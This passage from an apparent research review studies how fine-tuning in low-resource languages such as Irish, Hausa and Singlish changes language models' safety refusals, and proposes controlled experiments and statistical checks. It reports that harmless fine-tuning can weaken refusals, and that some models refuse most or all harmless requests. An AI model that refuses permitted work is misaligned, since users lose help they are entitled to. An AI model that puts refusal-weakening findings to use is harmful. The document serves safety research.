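| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Igbo and Igala, the adjusted model refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones, which suggests that it can tell them apart. In Hausa and Swahili, it refused both at about the same rate, so the adjustment increased refusals without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal rate for harmless requests in Hausa also contradicts the paper's claim that this rate stayed below 8% in Qwen. Refusals fell in Arabic, which has far more text than Igala, so the amount of text doesn't predict where the method works.

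Other results are weaker. After the adjustment, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless request in most languages. For four of the six languages, the model's published starting rate and gain add up to more than 100%, so some of these figures must be wrong. One person read 128 answers and found that many of the "refusals" from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were remarks about not understanding the language. Faruna therefore treats the gains for models of this size as upper bounds.

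### Precautions for a minority-language model

Someone fine-tuning a model for Irish or Hausa today can't rely on a proven recipe, but some precautions have evidence behind them.

The evidence best supports testing the model in both English and the target language, before and after fine-tuning. An English test alone would have missed the steep rise in Portuguese compliance that Hawkins and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B. Translated requests may still miss local problems. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built safety data in 60 languages and found that requests adapted to local culture exposed failures that plain translations missed. It also helps to record which language the model answers in, because English-only safety training often changed it.

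The tests should include ordinary requests, and someone who knows the language should read a sample of the answers. Without these checks, the untrained Hausa model would have seemed perfectly safe, and the Singlish model trained with DPO alone would have seemed successful even though it refused 69.4% of harmless requests. Some of the ordinary requests should contain alarming words, since those are the most likely to trigger needless refusals.

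A native speaker should also audit a random sample of the training examples, reading each question together with its answer. Audits do find errors, as the Irish one did, but this is only a precaution because nobody has yet shown that correcting those errors protects refusals. Even if a sample of 100 examples contained no serious errors, the rate of serious errors in the whole set could still be up to about 3%. If time is short, it makes sense to correct errors of meaning before awkward grammar.

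Mixing safety examples into the training data is promising but less certain. Guo and colleagues used ten refusals to reverse the damage from harmless English fine-tuning, and Lim and colleagues used thousands to restore refusals in Singlish. None of the experiments described here added refusals to an otherwise harmless dataset in a language with as little data as Irish, so the right number of refusals for such a language is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that short, plain refusals are safer training examples than careful discussions of dangerous subjects. The Singlish results are a strong reason to include harmless requests too, because leaving them out of the KTO stage raised needless refusals from 1.0% to 30.6%. Using refusals in both English and the target language is a sensible guess. Another option is to use gradients to filter out harmless examples that risk weakening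 refusals, but researchers have tried this only in English.

Developers may also be able to avoid fine-tuning. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a translation model to translate requests into English and the answers back. With their 8-billion-parameter models, this gave more fluent and correct answers in low-resource languages than asking the models to reply directly. They tested the method on everyday writing tasks, so a developer would still need to check how it affects refusals.

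## How can data effects be separated from language effects?

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the quality and the language of the training text one at a time, holding the other fixed. None of the studies of refusals described so far does both. The missing experiments would need little computing because Gemma-3-1B, the obvious model to start with, is small. Researchers could also reuse the training examples and test requests that Hawkins and colleagues have released. The main requirements would be native speakers' time and enough repeated runs to detect changes of a few percentage points.

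### Why the existing results can't settle the question

Of the eight languages that Hawkins and colleagues translated into, Irish is the only one at resource level 2 and the only one with more than 2% inaccurate examples. Across the eight, Spearman's rank correlation between resource level and the share of inaccurate examples is about −0.95. With so few languages and such a strong correlation, a regression that included both predictors could do little to separate their effects. The correlation alone makes the standard error of each effect about three times as large as it would be if the predictors were unrelated.

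The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the error counts. Every language except Irish had one or two inaccurate examples in a sample of 100. Among those seven languages the correlation is −0.92, but if the Danish and Greek reviewers had each found one fewer inaccurate example and the Chinese and Spanish reviewers one more, it would be +0.46. Resource level is also only moderately correlated (0.58) with the share of fully accurate examples. The audit therefore establishes that Irish has the lowest resource level and the worst translations, but not that translation gets steadily worse as text gets scarcer. To separate data effects from language effects, researchers need a level-2 language with good translations, or a better-resourced language with many errors of meaning.

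Research on another task shows that bad translation can cause much of an apparent language gap. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) examines XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators translated the test from English into 14 languages. A model trained on English examples scored 14.5 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 13.6 points lower in Urdu. With text machine-translated into each language and back into English, the gaps shrank to 3.8 and 3.1 points.

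Those last figures exaggerate the role of translation errors, because the model was now reading English. The study also reports scores for machine translations left in Swahili and Urdu, which imply gaps of 10.3 and 6.3 points. In this fairer comparison, switching to machine translation removed about 30% of the Swahili gap and about half of the Urdu gap. Some of that gain may have come from machine translation being more literal. But when native speakers relabelled 200 of the professionally translated Urdu items, they agreed with the original labels only 60% of the time, compared with 71% for Google's translations and 90.5% for the English originals. Professional translations can be inaccurate, so any repaired Irish examples should be audited too.

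### Repairing the Irish text

The most direct test is to correct the Irish examples and repeat the fine-tuning:

1. Native speakers compare all 1,000 Irish examples with the English originals. They note whether each error is in the instruction, the input or the response.
2. They correct wrong meanings and untranslated words, and leave everything else alone.
3. Other native speakers audit a random sample of both versions without knowing which is which.
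4. Researchers fine-tune copies of Gemma-3-1B on each version, with the same settings and several random seeds, and test them on the same harmful and ordinary requests.

Based on the original audit, the editors would have to correct about 430 examples, about 170 of which have errors of meaning. If the model complies with many more harmful requests when trained on the corrected data than on the original, the errors reduced compliance.

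However, editors who correct errors may also change the wording of the answers. Li and colleagues' experiments in English showed that rewording good answers can greatly change how often a model responds unsafely. As a control, the editors could make a version of the data in which they reword about 430 accurate examples and leave the errors in place. If compliance changes as much with that version as with the repaired one, the rewording is the cause.

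Repairing translated text also can't turn it into what an Irish speaker would have written. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, found a way to separate translation errors from missing local knowledge. They took examples that Russian and Chinese speakers had written from scratch, then translated them into English and back. This kept the subject matter but added translation errors. They compared the results with an equal number of examples translated from English originals.

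Models fine-tuned on the round-trip text did better than those fine-tuned on text translated from English. Chen and colleagues infer that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation errors. They tested general ability, not refusals, and chose languages that machines translate well, so translation errors could matter more in Irish. The same comparison would work for refusals if someone collected enough examples written by Irish speakers.

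### Damaging good text in another language

Researchers could also add errors to a good translation. To match the Irish error rates, they would have to make about 160 more of the 1,000 Portuguese examples inaccurate and about 130 more partly accurate. For Danish, the figures are about 150 and 90. Portuguese would suit this test because Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose so much after Portuguese fine-tuning that a smaller rise would be easy to see, but Danish is closer to Irish in resource level.

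The Portuguese errors should also be of the same kind as the Irish ones. Earlier experiments on damaged English text shuffled or deleted words, which doesn't resemble mistranslation. It would be better to have one translator put the faulty Irish examples into English with their mistakes intact, and another add those mistakes to the same examples in Portuguese. If an Irish question names the wrong river, the Portuguese one will too. Invented words and grammatical errors would be lost in this process, so a Portuguese speaker would have to add equivalents by hand.

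### Removing errors, or adding them by degrees

Deleting the inaccurate examples takes less work than correcting them, though someone still has to find them all. If 170 of the 1,000 Irish examples are inaccurate, deleting them leaves 830. As a control, researchers would delete 170 examples at random from the full set, leaving 830 with about 140 inaccurate ones among them. Because the two sets are the same size, a difference in compliance couldn't come from one having fewer examples.

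The change in compliance could still come from the deleted examples' subject matter, because Gemini may have made more mistakes on difficult or unusual examples. Researchers could check this with the Portuguese set, which contains the same examples, by deleting the corresponding 170, nearly all of which should be accurate. If compliance there also differs from compliance after deleting 170 random examples, subject matter is the likely reason.

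Varying the share of errors would give more information than comparing two versions. Researchers could prepare sets from the same 1,000 examples, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of them made inaccurate. A steady change in compliance would suggest that each error contributes a little, while a sudden change would suggest that errors matter only beyond some threshold. High error rates make a weak effect easier to detect and can show that errors change refusals, but only the sets with error rates near 17% are directly relevant to the Irish result.

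### Giving each language the same amount of text

A fair comparison between languages also needs equal amounts of training text, but there is more than one way to measure the amount. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, compared how many bytes the same content takes up in 1,155 languages and found large differences. Two datasets in different languages may therefore be the same size in bytes but contain very different amounts of information.

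The way researchers measure dataset size can make languages appear to differ when they don't. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) describes a test by Arnett and Bergen of whether a language's system of word endings affects how well models learn it. They used the models described in *Goldfish* (2024), which cover 350 languages. The developers of these models had adjusted the amount of training text for each language, so a language that needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content got 30 megabytes for every 10 of English. The apparent effect of word endings disappeared, and Arnett and Bergen concluded that it had come from how researchers measured dataset size.

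When fine-tuning, researchers can't equalise content, token count and training steps across languages at once. If every language gets the same 1,000 examples in the same number of steps, a language that needs more tokens per word gets more tokens. If every language gets the same number of tokens, that language gets less content. For example, if Irish needed 1.5 times as many tokens as Portuguese for the same content, equal token counts would give the Irish model only about 667 examples for every 1,000 in Portuguese. Researchers can therefore run the comparison twice, once with equal examples and once with equal tokens. A difference between languages that appears in both is unlikely to come from unequal amounts of text.

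### Changing how much Irish a model has seen

Even with equal fine-tuning data, comparing Irish with Portuguese can't separate the effect of the model's prior exposure to each language from the effects of grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Researchers could vary exposure alone by further pretraining one copy of Gemma-3-1B on Irish text and another on the same amount of Portuguese text, then fine-tuning both on the repaired Irish examples. McInerney and colleagues have already done extensive further pretraining on Irish with an 8-billion-parameter model.

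The extra pretraining could weaken refusals by itself, so the researchers would have to test both copies before fine-tuning and, if their refusal rates differed, repeat the safety training until the rates matched. A difference that appeared only after fine-tuning would then be good evidence that prior exposure matters.

Testing more languages would also help. Irish and Portuguese differ in so many ways that a gap between them can't be attributed to resource level. Maltese and Zulu are at level 2, like Irish. If carefully checked translations into both gave the same result as the repaired Irish data, scarce text would be a more likely explanation than something peculiar to Irish.

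### A worked example with invented numbers

The repair and damage experiments are most useful together because the combination provides clean and faulty text in two languages. The table gives invented changes in a model's compliance with harmful English requests, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning language | Clean text | Faulty text | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +30 | +22 | −8 |
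| Irish | +15 | +5 | −10 |
| Irish minus Portuguese | −15 | −17 | |

The data effect is the average effect of errors in the two languages:

½ × [(22 − 30) + (5 − 15)] = −9

The language effect is the average difference between Irish and Portuguese at the same quality:

½ × [(15 − 30) + (5 − 22)] = −16

The interaction is the difference between the effects of errors in Irish and in Portuguese:

(5 − 15) − (22 − 30) = −2

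Hawkins and colleagues' design includes only clean Portuguese and faulty Irish, which here would be +30 and +5. The 25-point gap could come from errors, language or both. With all four results, one can attribute 9 points to errors and 16 to language.

Errors keep compliance lower in this example, but the model might simply have become worse at answering, so the tests need ordinary requests too.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that the model complied with 30% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and that errors lower its compliance rate after fine-tuning from 60% to 52% in Portuguese and from 45% to 35% in Irish. The drops are similar in percentage points (8 and 10), but the relative drop is 13% in Portuguese and 22% in Irish. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

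### How precise would the answer be?

With 440 requests, a compliance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The interaction combines four such rates, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, at 4.8 points, and its 95% margin of error is about ±9 points. An interaction of −2 points would be indistinguishable from zero. The data and language effects are averages, so their margin is about ±5 points, and both would be distinguishable from zero in this example.

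That holds when researchers test all the models in English, where they share the same starting rate. If they test each model in its own language, the starting rates differ and add uncertainty, which widens the margin of error for the language effect to about 8 points. The data effect is no less precise, because the starting rate cancels out within each language.

Those margins ignore the fact that every model answers the same requests. Some requests are easy for any of the models to refuse, so comparing answers request by request removes part of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models, A and B:

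SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Here SE is the standard error, and the correlation is between the two models' scores on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. The formula gives this result when the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation among all four models, the margin for the interaction falls from about 9 points to 6.6. Narrowing it to 2 points would still take about 4,800 requests.

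Giving each model the same request several times also helps, because answers vary by chance. In one example, Miller calculates that averaging six answers to each question cuts the variance of a model's score by five-ninths. Collecting more answers could cut it by at most two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. For a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute because, although it removes the randomness in the answers, it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

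None of this reduces the variation between training runs. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the standard deviation between seeds was about 4 points. That much variation would alone give the interaction a margin of error of about 9 points with three seeds per version, or 4.5 points with twelve. Using twelve seeds for each of the four versions would require 48 fine-tuned models, far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues trained.

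The requests aren't fully independent either. SORRY-Bench has ten requests on each of 44 topics, and fine-tuning could affect all ten in a similar way. Miller shows how to correct standard errors for such grouping, and in one reading test the correction tripled the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses further safeguards that would suit this experiment. A null test compares two samples from the same model to check that the analysis doesn't find a difference where none exists. A positive control tests whether the analysis detects a change with a known effect. Researchers also decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible. If they chose 5 points, they could call the effect of translation errors negligible only if the whole confidence interval lay between −5 and +5. A statistically nonsignificant result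 wouldn't be enough.

### Invented languages as a test of novelty

Irish text might affect a model differently because it is unfamiliar, even when it contains no errors. Some evidence from English suggests that unfamiliar training text matters. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than after training on the original answers. One pass over its own Dolly answers lowered compliance slightly. But these results, like the gradient experiments, suggest the opposite of Gemma-3-1B's result with Irish.

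An invented language can make the effect of unfamiliarity easier to study because researchers control everything else. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) used "Fake-English", a copy of English Wikipedia with each character replaced by a different symbol. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) relabelled whole tokens instead, because changing the characters can alter how the tokenizer splits words. A relabelled copy has the same grammar, content and token count as the original and no translation errors, so any difference in its effect would have to come from the unfamiliar tokens.

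Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, report that harmless training in Newari, a low-resource language, and in two invented languages weakened models' refusals.

A relabelled copy is a poor substitute for a real foreign language, though. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on English and a relabelled copy of English. When the copy made up 10% of the text, the model learned it as well as if it had trained on about twice as much of the copy alone, evidently by using what it had learned from English. When French replaced the copy, with a separate vocabulary, the benefit almost disappeared, and the model learned French only as well as if it had trained on 1.05 times as much French alone.

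*BERT Cannot Align Characters* (2021) found a similar order. The models matched English characters most easily with those of Fake-English, less easily with German ones and far less easily with Greek ones. A relabelled copy can therefore test the effect of unfamiliar symbols but not of unfamiliar grammar. The copy is also less familiar to a model than Irish, because the model has seen some Irish. Even if a relabelled copy strongly affected refusals, the model's limited familiarity with Irish might affect them only weakly.

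Researchers can add grammatical differences by changing one property at a time, such as word order, as *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022) describes. However, *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) explains that the more closely an artificial language resembles a real one, the harder it is to know exactly how two such languages differ. According to *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), the rules used to alter real text can also leave errors behind, which would bring back the problem the invented language was supposed to remove.

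Well-known constructed languages such as Esperanto wouldn't solve these problems, because a model's pretraining data may include information about them. *ConlangBench* (2026) gathered more than 320,000 words from 21 constructed languages, with their English meanings, from existing sources.

### What the possible results would mean

The repair and damage experiments could each succeed or fail independently. The table gives the most natural explanation for the main combinations in Gemma-3-1B.

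| Repairing the Irish text | Damaging the Portuguese text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rises as much as with clean Portuguese | Most of the rise disappears | Translation errors caused the Irish exception |
| No real change | No real change | The exception comes from the language or the model's exposure to it |
| Compliance rises part of the way | Part of the rise disappears | Errors and language both contribute |
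| Compliance rises a lot | No real change | Errors matter mainly in a language the model barely knows |
| No real change | Most of the rise disappears | Errors can prevent a rise, but something else also prevents one in Irish |

The same tests on Llama-3.2-1B would be a useful check, because that model complied with harmful English requests more often even after training on the faulty Irish text. If repairing the text raised compliance in Gemma but not in Llama, researchers would still have to explain why the same errors affected only one of them. An obvious possible explanation is the amount of Irish each model had seen, which the experiment with extra pretraining could test.

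### What would remain mixed together

Some differences between languages would remain even in a well-designed experiment. Script is the easiest to deal with. Irish, Portuguese and Danish all use the Latin alphabet, so comparisons among them largely avoid differences in script, but comparisons with Greek or Hindi don't.

Tokenisation is harder to separate, because researchers can't give a model a new tokeniser without retraining much of it. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) treats tokenisation as a property of the model rather than an outside source of error. On that view, the way Gemma splits Irish words is part of the language effect. This is reasonable for predicting the effects of fine-tuning Gemma in Irish, but the result may not hold for a model with another tokeniser.

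Culture is also tied to language. All the examples began as English text, so even a perfect Irish translation contains questions Gemini generated to resemble those of an English-speaking user. Native speakers could write new examples that are natural in each language, but the subject matter would then differ between languages.

The judge's accuracy may differ between languages, so local-language tests would need people to label a sample of answers from each of the four versions. Even comparisons within Irish need this check, because a model trained on repaired text may write clearer Irish, which would make its harmful answers easier for the judge to detect.
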